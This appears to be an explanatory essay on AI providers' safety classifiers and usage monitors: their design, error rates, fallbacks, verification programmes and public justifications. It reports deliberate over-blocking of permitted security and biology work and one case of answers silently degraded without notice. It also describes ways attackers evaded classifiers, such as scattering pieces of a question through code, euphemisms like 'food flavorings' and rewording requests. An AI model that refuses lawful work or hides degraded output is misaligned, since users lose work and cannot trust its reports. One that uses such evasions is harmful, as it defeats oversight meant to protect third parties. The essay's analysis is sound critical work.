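# AI safety classifiers that monitor users: risk control or protection for the provider

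## What usage monitors are and the two readings of their purpose

Companies that sell access to AI models also monitor how customers use them. Automated systems check requests and answers for signs of danger, and a match can lead the company to block the answer, send the request to a weaker model or close the customer's account. In autumn 2026, OpenAI banned the account of a security researcher known online as log4j, citing "cyber abuse". Puzzled by oddly well-targeted advertisements, log4j had used OpenAI's tools to take apart the software on their own Samsung television and reported finding code that collects audio, screenshots and viewing habits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cybersecurity bounty hunter says Samsung TVs use AI to record audio*. The researcher said the work was local analysis that did not involve looking for flaws to exploit, and blamed the ban on a primitive classifier.

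Providers present such systems as controls on misuse. Critics answer that they mostly keep the company out of trouble.

### Classifiers, refusals and monitors

A safety classifier is a separate automated system that scores a request or an answer for one category of harm and triggers an action when the score passes a threshold. Anthropic builds its classifiers from its own Claude models, either by prompting a model or by training it specially for the task. It runs several at once, each for a different kind of violation (*Building safeguards for Claude*, 2025).

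Developers also train the model that talks to the user to refuse certain requests itself, and the refusal arrives as an ordinary reply. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a help page for its coding agent Codex, distinguishes this training from classifiers. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse plainly malicious requests, such as help with stealing credentials, and added classifier-based monitors that pass suspicious traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. Because the two mechanisms are separate, a provider can make a classifier stricter or looser without retraining the main model, and a classifier can cut off an answer that the main model has already begun to write. A user who gets the model to comply still has to get past the classifier.

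Providers can also restrict a model through standing instructions placed ahead of every conversation, and the result looks much the same to users as a classifier's. In October 2026 users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found that it would no longer copy existing video games. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* (2026) reported that Anthropic employee Addy Osmani had confirmed the cause, two sentences added to the agent's prompt, which required no classifier. Users who are refused often cannot tell which mechanism was responsible, so log4j's diagnosis of a primitive classifier is a guess, though a reasonable one.

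Classifiers that score one exchange at a time can miss an attacker who splits a job into steps that each look innocent. Providers therefore add other checks, and "usage monitor" here means the whole system of classifiers, analysis of accounts over time, and human review. Anthropic, for instance, summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries for patterns that only show in aggregate, such as an automated influence campaign. Its investigators also compare unusual spikes in an account's activity with typical use. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes an extension of this approach that entered public beta in November 2026. It looks for misuse spread across many requests at companies whose conversations Anthropic does not retain, while the data stay in the customer's own cloud. "Escalation" means any step beyond the single request,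 from human review of the account to a ban or a report to the police.

### Two kinds of error

A classifier produces a false positive when it flags a harmless request and a false negative when it lets a harmful one through. Lowering the threshold for flagging catches more harmful requests but also stops more harmless ones, so every provider has to choose how to balance the two errors.

Published figures suggest that classifiers interrupt few conversations. Sharma and colleagues, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), tested classifiers for chemical-weapons content on 5,000 conversations from Anthropic's chat service. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), ran a successor silently alongside live traffic, and it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, or one in 2,000. Some of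 the flagged traffic may have been harmful, so neither number is strictly a false positive rate. Both also average over all users, most of whom never discuss anything close to the subject.

A classifier can flag few exchanges and still be wrong about a large share of those it flags. Suppose, for illustration, that one exchange in 100,000 is truly dangerous, and that a classifier flags one in 2,000, including every dangerous one. Out of 100,000 exchanges it flags 50, and 49 of those come from people who were doing nothing wrong. When real misuse is rare, a high share of false flags is hard to avoid, even with a good classifier.

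Some false positives are deliberate. For its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic blocks a range of probably harmless cybersecurity requests to miss fewer harmful ones. It calls this range the safety margin and made it wider than for earlier models.

### Dual use and reverse engineering

Cybersecurity needs such a margin more than most fields because much of it is dual use, meaning that the same work or knowledge serves both attackers and defenders. OpenAI's examples include penetration testing (breaking into a system at its owner's request), vulnerability research and malware analysis. Anthropic calls all security capabilities dual use and sorts them by how much more they help one side than the other.

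Prohibited use, at one end of the scale, includes activities such as writing ransomware, where attackers gain far more than defenders. High-risk dual use covers the daily work of professional testers, such as developing an exploit, which is code that turns a flaw into access. Low-risk dual use includes finding flaws that other available tools can also find. Benign use includes debugging and patching. Anthropic observes that a legitimate penetration test differs from a crime in who does the work and under what authorization. A classifier has little to score beyond the text of a request, which seldom proves either one.

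Reverse engineering means working out how a program or device functions from its finished form, without its source code or design. Most commercial software is sold as machine code, which people cannot easily read, so an analyst uses tools to convert it into a readable form and then tests guesses against the running product. Security teams do this to malware to learn what it does and how to remove it. Business Today's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI from cloning video games and reverse engineering* also lists troubleshooting compatibility problems and checking code for security as uses. Owners use it to repair or revive products that the manufacturer no longer supports.

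A programmer used Claude Opus to help him speed up Plex, an app for playing a personal film library, on his 2019 LG television. The app's profile screen took about 30 seconds to load. LG offers ordinary developers no public toolkit for fast native apps, so he gained administrator access to the television, extracted its system libraries and analysed the machine code with the program Ghidra. Claude helped him trace references and addresses but was sometimes wrong, so he checked every hypothesis on the television. His replacement app shows the profile screen in about 3 seconds, according to Kiến Thức's *Claude Opus giúp tăng tốc ứng dụng Plex trên TV LG*. In the software trade, making one product work with another whose maker has not published the necessary details is called interoperability.

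The same skills also have two kinds of harmful use that are easy to confuse. An intruder can take a product apart to find a way into other people's systems, which harms the owners of those systems. Someone can also take it apart to clone it or bypass its licence check, which harms the company that made the software. Anthropic's published categories for its cyber classifiers list malware reverse engineering as benign use and game modding as out of scope. They contain no separate entry for ordinary consumer software, such as a television's.

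### Risk control and shielding

The purpose of usage monitors has two competing readings. On the first, a monitor is a risk control that lowers the chance or size of harm to other people. Providers describe their monitors this way, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* gives the prevention of real-world harm as its purpose. On the second, a monitor protects the provider by lowering its legal, regulatory or reputational exposure, whether or not it also reduces harm. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude AI blocks video game cloning and reverse-engineering* gave this as the most obvious explanation for the restrictions of autumn 2026, suggesting that AI companies were protecting themselves in advance from lawsuits by software makers. The journalist inferred this before Anthropic had commented.

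The legal exposure is real, but its size is uncertain. Section 1201 of the US copyright statute forbids "trafficking" in (here, supplying) tools that break digital locks. *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* (2026) raises the possibility that suppliers of AI tools could face liability under that rule. But Congress wrote it with specialised lock-breaking tools in mind. The paper describes Claude as a less likely target than Reverse Engineer Anything, a popular tool for AI-assisted analysis, and that tool as a less likely target than one built for cloning apps.

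Both readings are best treated as claims about what monitors do rather than why companies use them. Motives inside a large company are mixed and mostly hidden, and a lawyer and a safety researcher may support the same block for different reasons. A block's effects on the world and on the company's position leave more evidence. A single measure can also serve both functions or neither.

Child protection is the clearest case of monitoring that both reduces harm and protects the provider. Anthropic compares digital fingerprints of uploaded images with databases of known child sexual abuse material and reports matches to the authorities. This helps investigators and victims, and a company found to have ignored such images would face serious trouble.

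Risk control can also run against the provider's immediate interest. Anthropic's *Security* page lists a report of September 2026 in which the company describes operations that tried to use Claude for malicious activity over the preceding eight months. Other defenders can learn from the cases. Anthropic, meanwhile, puts on record that criminals use its product, which any regulator or plaintiff can quote. (Openness may earn it some goodwill too, so the exposure is a net effect that nobody has measured.)

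Some refusals would only shield the provider. Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used server software, became public in December 2021, and vulnerability scanners now detect it. If a model refused to find it, an attacker would be no worse off, but the provider would still avoid a headline about an AI that finds holes in servers.

Some blocks appear to benefit no one. BuzzArena's *Ils supprimaient la publicité de leur TV Xiaomi avec Claude* reported that a journalist lost administrator access to his LG television when he installed a program that strips out advertising. When he asked Claude to restore it, the current model, Opus 5.5, blocked the search and suggested the older Opus 4.8, which then stopped at a file with "root" in its name. It is hard to name anyone this protected. LG might object to owners having administrator access, but a keyword in a file name is a poor guide to legal risk.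 Some of these cases are errors. The OpenAI engineer Tarun Gogineni called the Codex blocks on reverse engineering largely accidental, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads*.

### Four tests

Most monitors plausibly both control risk and protect the provider to some degree, so the useful evidence comes from cases where a monitor designed for one purpose would look different from a monitor designed for the other. Four questions identify such cases.

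One test of a monitor's purpose is whether it stops what it targets. A risk control has to work against people who try to get round it. A monitor meant to protect the provider can be weaker, because a filter that a determined attacker defeats in ten minutes might still help a company argue that it took precautions. The usual evidence is red teaming, in which a developer invites people to break the system. Cunningham and colleagues, who all work at Anthropic, report more than 1,700 hours of it against their classifiers. Nobody found a jailbreak, a way of prompting past the safeguards, that drew answers to all eight target questions in detail comparable to an unguarded model's. The questions concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the result is weak evidence about classifiers for cybersecurity. An effective filter also protects the provider, so passing this test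 doesn't rule out protection as the purpose.

One way to distinguish the two purposes is to check whether a monitor's strictness follows uplift, which is what the model adds to a person's ability to do harm beyond the tools already available. Anthropic uses uplift in a draft scale for rating jailbreaks. On that scale, a jailbreak that led a model to Log4Shell before any other tool could find it would count as severe, while the same behaviour today scores zero. A monitor built to control risk should therefore be strictest where the model can do more than other tools, and loosen as those tools catch up, whereas one built to protect the provider should be strictest where lawsuits or bad press are most likely. These predictions often overlap because dangerous things also make headlines, so the informative cases are those where they differ. A cruder check is whether changing the wording of a request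 changes the result. Phonandroid's *L'IA Claude refuserait de modifier votre TV connectée pour supprimer les pubs* reported that after a Reddit user's television project triggered Claude's safeguards, others advised him to avoid terms like "hacking" and speak of "improving" the interface. If the advice works, which the article does not establish, the block was tracking vocabulary more closely than danger.

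One test of a provider's purpose is whether it measures how many lawful users it blocks and gives them a way through. False positives hurt customers but do little to weaken the provider's own protection, so a company that only wanted protection would have weak reasons to count them. It would have some, because blocked customers leave, so a good record here is also consistent with ordinary commercial motives. Besides overall flag rates, the evidence to look for is verified access, a programme that loosens the classifiers for people who prove their identity and purpose. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* does this for security professionals, though Anthropic warns that approved users may still be blocked on permitted work. An earlier version of the page, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, also acknowledged that Anthropic would sometimes reject eligible applicants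 by mistake. Such a programme is needed because the filters can block work that the company's rules allow, such as examining the security of one's own television. Anthropic's Usage Policy does not prohibit lawful security research on systems that the user owns, and it states that a block is not in itself evidence of a violation.

Most of the bans in Anthropic's policy protect third parties, such as patients, voters, children and the users of a power grid. A few protect the company's own business and have little to do with public safety, such as the ban on training other AI models on Claude's output without permission. The ban on intellectual property infringement, which Osmani cited to justify the rule against recreating games, fits either reading equally well. Copying a game harms the studio that made it, but the studio is also the party most likely to sue Anthropic. Anthropic also intends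 its cyber classifiers to block requests to build stalkerware, software that lets one person secretly track another's phone. The targets of stalkerware will probably never sue anyone, so this block is better evidence of concern for third parties, although a stalking case traced to Claude would also bring Anthropic bad publicity.

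## How a request is screened and what follows a flag

### From written rules to a classifier

Anthropic's main classifiers start from a constitution, a document that lists in ordinary language what the classifier should allow and block. In the chemical-weapons constitution that Sharma and colleagues described in 2025, allowed topics include explaining high-school chemistry and naming common medications, while blocked topics include acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. The researchers considered the allowed list essential for limiting refusals of harmless questions.

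A language model then turns the rules into training examples. Sharma and colleagues had a model with no training to refuse write requests for every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. To vary the examples, they translated and rephrased them, wrapped them in known jailbreaks and had a model invent new attacks. They added harmless requests from contractors so that the classifier would learn what ordinary use looks like. Finally, they fine-tuned Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, by continuing its training on this one task with the labelled examples.

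To change what a classifier blocks, the company can edit the rules, generate new examples and retrain it. Anthropic did this in August 2026 for the biology classifier on Fable 5, which had launched in June with almost all biology questions blocked. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff spent several weeks rewriting the constitution to exempt uses such as interpreting lab results, with comments from experts inside and outside the company. They then produced new training data and retrained the classifier. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger it. In Anthropic's own tests, biology requests sent to a weaker model fell by about 85%. A drop that large implies that most of the biology requests blocked until then were ones Anthropic was willing to answer.

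### Screening the request and the answer

The classifier first scores the request, which includes much more than the user's latest message. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says that on Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, the checks cover everything the model reads, including stored memory, files, connected services and web search results. In Claude Code, the first request of a session also includes the project's standing instructions and the status of its code repository. Anthropic's Claude Code documentation page *Model configuration* warns that a repository with security or biology material can trigger a classifier before the user has asked for anything unusual.

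If the request passes, the classifier keeps scoring as the model answers. Sharma and colleagues trained their output classifier to predict at every token (a word or part of a word) whether the full answer will turn out to be harmful. When the score exceeds the threshold, the system stops the answer. This also depends on the surrounding software working correctly. In one early test, an implementation error let up to 128 more tokens through after a flag.

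The 2025 system used separate classifiers for the request and the answer, and Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could exploit this separation. An attacker could scatter the pieces of a dangerous question through a block of computer code and tell the model to put them together. An attacker could also have the model refer to chemicals as "food flavorings". The answer then contained little that a classifier scoring only the answer would flag.

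Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an exchange classifier, which evaluates both sides of a conversation. It first scores the request alone. As the model writes its answer, the classifier scores it in batches, always with the request, so the "food flavorings" appear next to the instruction that gave them their meaning. The rate of serious successful attacks in red teaming fell by about half. The computation required rose by 50%, because a larger model now had to process every answer.

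### The two-stage cascade

To reduce the compute needed, Cunningham and colleagues split the work into two stages. A lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that uses more compute. A flag at the first stage has no effect on the user, so frequent false flags there are acceptable. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images, where a lightweight first layer rejected most of the candidates.

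In the original version of the cascade, the first classifier was a language model about a third the size of the second. It passed about 10% of traffic on to the second, but it had to read everything and accounted for about 77% of the system's total cost.

The final version replaces it with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to calculations that the main model has already made. While Claude writes, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, for each token. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm:

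p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a stands for the activations, w for the weights and b for a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Running a probe takes very little computation. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues calculated that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate model.

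The researchers had to solve two problems to make the probe usable. First, one odd word can make the score spike, so they averaged the score over 16 tokens in training, and the live system uses a running average. Second, each training label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe has to make a prediction at every point. A harmful exchange and a harmless one can share an innocent opening, and ordinary training would lead the probe to rate that opening as 50% likely to be harmful. The researchers gave more weight to the tokens where the probe's harm score was highest, so it could rate the opening as harmless.

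When the probe's score passes a threshold, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange. The system combines the two raw scores, weighting the probe 55% and the Haiku classifier 45%. Together they did better than either alone, apparently because the two classifiers make different mistakes.

This is the system that flagged 0.05% of exchanges in its silent trial, which ran on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, so fewer than one in 100 of the exchanges that looked suspicious to the probe ended in a flag. Cunningham and colleagues compare four designs:

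| System | Computing cost, relative to separate classifiers | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade of language models | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The clear gain in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* is in cost. The paper reports that the new system adds roughly 1% to the cost of running the model on Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system. It also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%. But its table shows that refusals fell by only about a third against the newer version of the separate classifiers, and that the final system refused slightly more than the two designs before it.

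Other developers use similar cascades. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on an AI processor, summarises their published descriptions and reports that OpenAI runs two tiers of checks against biological misuse on all traffic to GPT-5's thinking models. A fast classifier checks the topic, and a reasoning model then decides whether the user may see the response. It also reports that Google DeepMind's probe refers about 8% of traffic to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and that the combination performs better than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost.

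In all of these designs, the second classifier, which uses more compute, never processes an exchange that the first one lets through, so a miss at the first stage is final. To limit such misses in their first cascade, Cunningham and colleagues set the first-stage threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from internal red teaming.

### The safety margin

The second threshold determines what happens to the user, and small changes in method can greatly change how much traffic is refused. Sharma and colleagues set their 2025 prototype to favour robustness, and it refused about 44% of traffic to Anthropic's chat service. An improved classifier for the same rules refused about 1.7%.

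Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that, because of the safety margin, a request to Fable 5 must look very clearly safe to avoid being blocked. In cybersecurity, Anthropic intends the model's classifiers to block all prohibited uses and, for now, high-risk dual-use work by professional testers. They also block a large fraction of low-risk dual-use work, which makes up much of the margin. Anthropic does not intend them to block benign work such as debugging, but it accepts that some will be blocked because of the margin.

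The margin also limits the damage from a jailbreak. A jailbreak that gets a user slightly past the classifier only opens up requests that are probably harmless, and the user needs a stronger one to reach dangerous requests.

In June 2026, Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic judged that the method had produced only borderline behaviour, and found that weaker models could do the same. It nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the method in over 99% of cases, and said that this classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

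### Monitoring across requests

Both the exchange classifier and the safety margin can miss a task that an attacker splits across many innocent-looking conversations, so providers also analyse accounts over time. Anthropic is adding what it calls account trust signals to its safeguards, according to its page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, which does not list the signals.

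When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it applied safety checks to whole accounts but planned to check single requests instead in most cases. In *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, a blog post from April, the developer Vaughan reported that users saw a banner about "multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk" in their conversations. After repeated flags, OpenAI could send all of an account's requests to a weaker model until the user joined its verification programme or the restriction lapsed.

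### Refusal, fallback and hidden answers

The simplest outcome of a flag is a refusal. On Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic always refuses requests that its classifiers identify as distillation, meaning attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning. For most other flags it prefers a fallback, which re-runs the request on a less capable model. The Claude Code documentation gave these destinations in late November 2026:

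| Model in use | After a cybersecurity flag | After a biology flag |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | Refusal |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Sonnet 5 | Refusal |

A fallback is meant to limit harm by using a weaker model. When Anthropic tested the Amazon findings, however, Opus 4.8 identified the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, and even the small Haiku 4.5 could produce the exploit demonstration. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests, which is too strong as a general claim. With a fallback, the user loses whatever the stronger model adds but may still get help with the task.

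Fallbacks on Fable 5 were much more common than one might expect from the 0.05% flag rate. SecurityWeek reported that at least 95% of sessions at launch ran without a fallback, so up to one in 20 had at least one. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a session can contain many exchanges and the 0.05% comes from a weapons classifier on Sonnet 4.5, while Fable 5 has classifiers for several subjects and a wider safety margin. The per-session figure is the better guide for someone working with Fable 5.

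After a fallback, the Claude Code session stays on the weaker model until the user switches back manually. The text that triggered the flag is still in the conversation and can trigger another, so Anthropic suggests editing the earlier message before switching back.

The weaker model can also run at a lower effort level, the setting that controls how much it reasons, because Claude Code keeps the level of the flagged request. A session on Opus 5.5 at its default of "medium" therefore continues on Opus 4.8 at "medium", although Opus 4.8 normally starts at "high". For biologists, the first flag on Fable 5 moves the session to Opus 5, and a second biology flag there ends in a refusal. One false positive can lower the quality of a long session, including work unrelated to the flagged request.

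OpenAI's fallback to GPT-5.2 began with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, and by April Vaughan listed GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 among the models it covered. In November, *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus* (Cornelißen, 2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI had diverged, with Claude Code switching models and OpenAI restricting or banning Codex accounts.

Tech Jacks Solutions reported that for about two days in June 2026, when Fable 5 launched, a classifier degraded the model's responses to certain developer queries, with no notice on screen and no signal that software could log. By 11 June, Anthropic had acknowledged making the "wrong tradeoff" and replaced this with a visible switch to Opus 4.8, but left the threshold unchanged. This account is second-hand. Axios had described an automatic handover to Opus 4.8 for cyber and biology requests from the start, so the hidden degradation probably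 affected only some of the flagged queries.

One argument for hiding flags from users is security, since a visible flag shows attackers which wording to change. But a hidden flag leaves an honest user with bad work and no reason to suspect the cause. It also hides the classifier's mistakes from the people best placed to report them.

### When the user is told

Anthropic now shows a notice in the conversation when it switches models and labels the answer with the model that wrote it. Users can also choose to be asked before each switch. The arrangement has gaps for subagents, the separate background helpers to which Claude Code often hands parts of a job. By default, a flagged subagent request re-runs on the weaker model without a pause, and the documentation mentions a notice only for the main conversation.

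Companies that build products on Claude get no automatic fallback unless they set it up. They receive a machine-readable reason for the stop and decide what to tell their customers. OpenAI at first showed its notices only in a test version of the Codex command-line tool, with other versions due within days. However, the logs of API requests named the model that had answered.

Anthropic's billing rules are a rare clue to how accurate its classifiers are. Anthropic does not charge for a request that a cybersecurity classifier blocks before any output, but it does charge if the classifier concerns biology, distillation or the development of frontier language models. It charges in those three categories to discourage coordinated attempts to probe the safeguards. Anthropic says its false positive rates were lowest there as of September 2026, which implies that the cybersecurity classifiers flag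 harmless requests more often.

Anthropic warns in the Claude Code documentation that people who do security testing, hacking competitions or biology should expect frequent fallbacks, which it describes as "expected routing for these domains, not an account flag". The statement leaves open whether a record of fallbacks can still count in the separate analysis of accounts over time.

### How often a flag is right

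Because misuse is rare, even an accurate classifier can be wrong in most of its flags, and a second stage only partly repairs this. Suppose that one session in 10,000 is malicious, and that a classifier catches 95% of malicious sessions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The share of its flags that are right is:

(0.0001 × 0.95) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.9%

More than 99 flags in 100 are wrong, even though the classifier judges about 99% of all sessions correctly.

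Now add a second stage that keeps 95% of the true hits and only 2% of the false ones. For a million sessions, the numbers look like this:

| | Malicious sessions | Harmless sessions | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before screening | 100 | 999,900 | |
| Flagged by the first stage | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Still flagged after the second stage | 90 | 200 | 31% |

The second stage misses about five more malicious sessions but avoids flagging about 9,800 harmless ones. About two in three of the remaining flags are still wrong. That error rate may be tolerable when a flagged user gets an answer from a weaker model, but much less so when the user is banned.

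The 31% figure also assumes that the two stages make independent errors, which real classifiers don't quite do. If one classifier flags a harmless request, another is likely to flag it too. If the second stage kept 20% of the false hits instead of 2%, only about 4% of the final flags would be correct. In Anthropic's system, the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier correlate less than those of two ordinary classifiers, which reduces the problem. But the probe's score makes up 55% of the final score, so some of its mistakes will carry through.

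### The task without the authorization

Much of this error would remain even with a better classifier, because the text of a request seldom proves who is asking or with what permission. For example, a router's owner, a tester working for the manufacturer and an intruder could all upload the same firmware and ask for its weaknesses in the same words.

Users can state in writing that they have permission. Vaughan, for example, advises programmers to phrase requests defensively and to add a note to their project files stating that all security code is for defending their own systems. A criminal can copy the same note, so attackers can easily get past a classifier that gives the note weight. Honest users gain nothing from writing it if the classifier ignores it.

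In biology, too, legitimate and dangerous requests can look alike. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research.

Information from outside the conversation can make flags much more accurate. If one session in 100 were malicious among a certain group of accounts, the first-stage classifier in the example would be right in about 49% of its flags, instead of 0.9%. This is the best argument for looking at accounts over time, but repeated flags are poor evidence of which group an account belongs to. Someone who takes firmware apart for a living will set off the classifier repeatedly for the same innocent reason, so a long record of flags can belong to a professional as easily as to an intruder. Anthropic says it expects to keep blocking high-risk dual-use work on Fable 5 until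 it has better ways to limit access to "known good actors", which requires checking who the users are.

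## How providers justify the monitors in public

Anthropic and OpenAI defend their cyber monitors in public as what lets them sell a powerful model to everyone. Anthropic has made the case at greater length, mostly in its posts on Fable 5. The argument has five steps:

1. The model is dangerous in the wrong hands. Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic rates Mythos 5 above every other model, and above all but the most skilled human experts, at finding and exploiting software flaws.
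2. Training the model to refuse is not enough, because some users will find prompts that get past the training. Anthropic therefore adds classifiers and later analysis of misuse patterns, on the principle that several imperfect barriers together are hard to get through.
3. Nobody can verify the context inside a chat. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone patching a program or from someone planning to break into it.
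4. The classifiers therefore block ambiguous requests as well as plainly dangerous ones, plus a safety margin of probably harmless ones.
5. With those requests blocked, the company can offer everyone the rest of what the model does.

Anthropic has since added evidence for the first step. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. The gap is modest, and Anthropic ran the test itself. A security firm that Anthropic does not name provided a result more relevant to uplift. Of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found, one in six had been missed by every other leading model the firm tried. If the firm is right, Mythos can help an attacker find some bugs that those models miss, but at least one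 of them found the remaining five in six.

### Anthropic's four categories

In early July 2026 Anthropic published the four categories of cybersecurity work that it trains Fable 5's classifiers to tell apart.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware; sabotage of power or water systems; hiding malware from antivirus software | Block all of it |
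| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; writing exploits; breaking out of a virtual machine | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other models can already find; testing encryption protocols | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as safety margin |
| Benign use | Fixing known flaws; analysing logs after an attack; reverse engineering malware | Allow, though the safety margin will catch some |

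Anthropic grants that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, including ways of evading detection. It prohibits them anyway because they can do so much harm and turn up so often in real attacks. It also lists activities that are out of scope for these classifiers, among them game modding and cheating, solving captchas and scraping websites. (The October rule against recreating games is a separate measure.)

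Vulnerability finding appears in two of the categories. Anthropic means to block only "high-uplift" finding, of flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find. For the rest, it relies on a long-standing view in the security community that defenders gain more than attackers from a report showing what to fix. But the classifiers block the model from generating exploits automatically, because attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public report or a patch.

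The high-uplift rule is hard to apply in advance. Until someone has analysed a program, nobody knows whether it contains a flaw that only Fable could find, so the classifier has to go by what the request looks like. Anthropic's later models use a distinction that is easier to detect, between source code and binaries (finished machine code). Anthropic said in September, in the system card (the technical report published with a model) for Fable 5.1, that the model would allow vulnerability discovery in source code. Cornelißen found that the November announcement of Fable 5.2 still lists vulnerability analysis of binaries among the blocked tasks.

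This distinction has some basis in risk, since an outsider attacking commercial software usually has only the binary. But a television's owner also has only the binary, so the rule favours people who make software over people who bought it. Attackers can also read open-source code as easily as defenders can.

Anthropic's treatment of malware analysis has also become less clear. Its July list classed the work as benign, but in October the page for its Cyber Verification Program warned that the classifiers on its generally available models might interrupt it. The current version of that page lists malware analysis as a use for Defense Access, the lowest verified tier. Both positions can be accurate, because the July list describes what Anthropic intends for one model, while the later pages describe what users encounter across several. In practice, though, malware analysts who were told in July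 that their work was allowed are now told that they may need to verify their identity.

### OpenAI's account

OpenAI's justification starts from its own risk policy, the Preparedness Framework, which grades models by dangerous capability. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity, which requires additional safeguards. In February 2026 the company announced "automated classifier-based monitors" as one of these safeguards. It acknowledged in the same post that restrictions meant to prevent harm had historically hindered good-faith work.

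OpenAI claims less for its monitors than Anthropic does. Its Codex help page refers to "slowing misuse". In its February post, OpenAI predicts that many cyber-capable models will soon be widely available, including open-weight models that people can download and run without a provider watching. It concludes that its best tools should reach defenders first. By this reasoning, a monitor gives defenders more time, but blocking unverified defenders takes away some of that time.

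OpenAI has offered reassurance, but no numbers, about how many people the monitors affect. In February it expected them to affect "a very small portion of traffic" and said it was still calibrating its classifiers. In late November *Cybersecurity checks*, its help page for developers who build on its models, still referred to "only a small portion" and to systems "still being calibrated". By then one OpenAI model, GPT-6 Cyber, was in the company's top grade, "Critical". OpenAI may restart calibration with each new model, but after nine months it can no longer excuse mistakes as a temporary result of calibration.

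A small share of all traffic can still be most of one profession's traffic. CafeF's *Chuyên gia bảo mật bị OpenAI khóa tài khoản "oan"* (2026) reported an internal OpenAI test on advanced security requests, such as building chains of exploits and bypassing logins. The specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of them, and the standard GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%. Because the test covered the riskiest kind of work, it doesn't measure how often OpenAI blocks harmless requests by mistake, but it does show that a professional tester without special access can get almost none of this work done.

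OpenAI also treats reverse engineering differently than Anthropic does in its July list. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) includes binary reverse engineering, without limiting it to malware, among the tasks on which verified defenders get fewer classifier refusals than unverified users.

The same post illustrates the difference with a request for a working exploit of a published flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites. For an ordinary user, GPT-5.5 either declined to write the exploit or showed a notice that the chat had been flagged and suggested rephrasing. For a verified user, it wrote the exploit. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* warns, however, that rewording a request does not change whether it is allowed. The suggestion and the warning can both be true if the policy is based on the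 task but the classifier reacts to the wording, which is the weakness critics complain about.

Other large providers appear in this debate mainly as Anthropic's partners. Google, Amazon and Microsoft are helping to draft the severity scale for jailbreaks. With a shared scale, the companies could rate failures the same way, but each would still have to decide what to block.

### What the companies concede

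Anthropic blocked harmless requests on purpose and expected users to find this frustrating. It also concedes that making any model fully jailbreak-proof is probably impossible. In the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic called breaking its cyber safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Fortune (2026) reported that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had joined the company a month earlier, described the safeguards as "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

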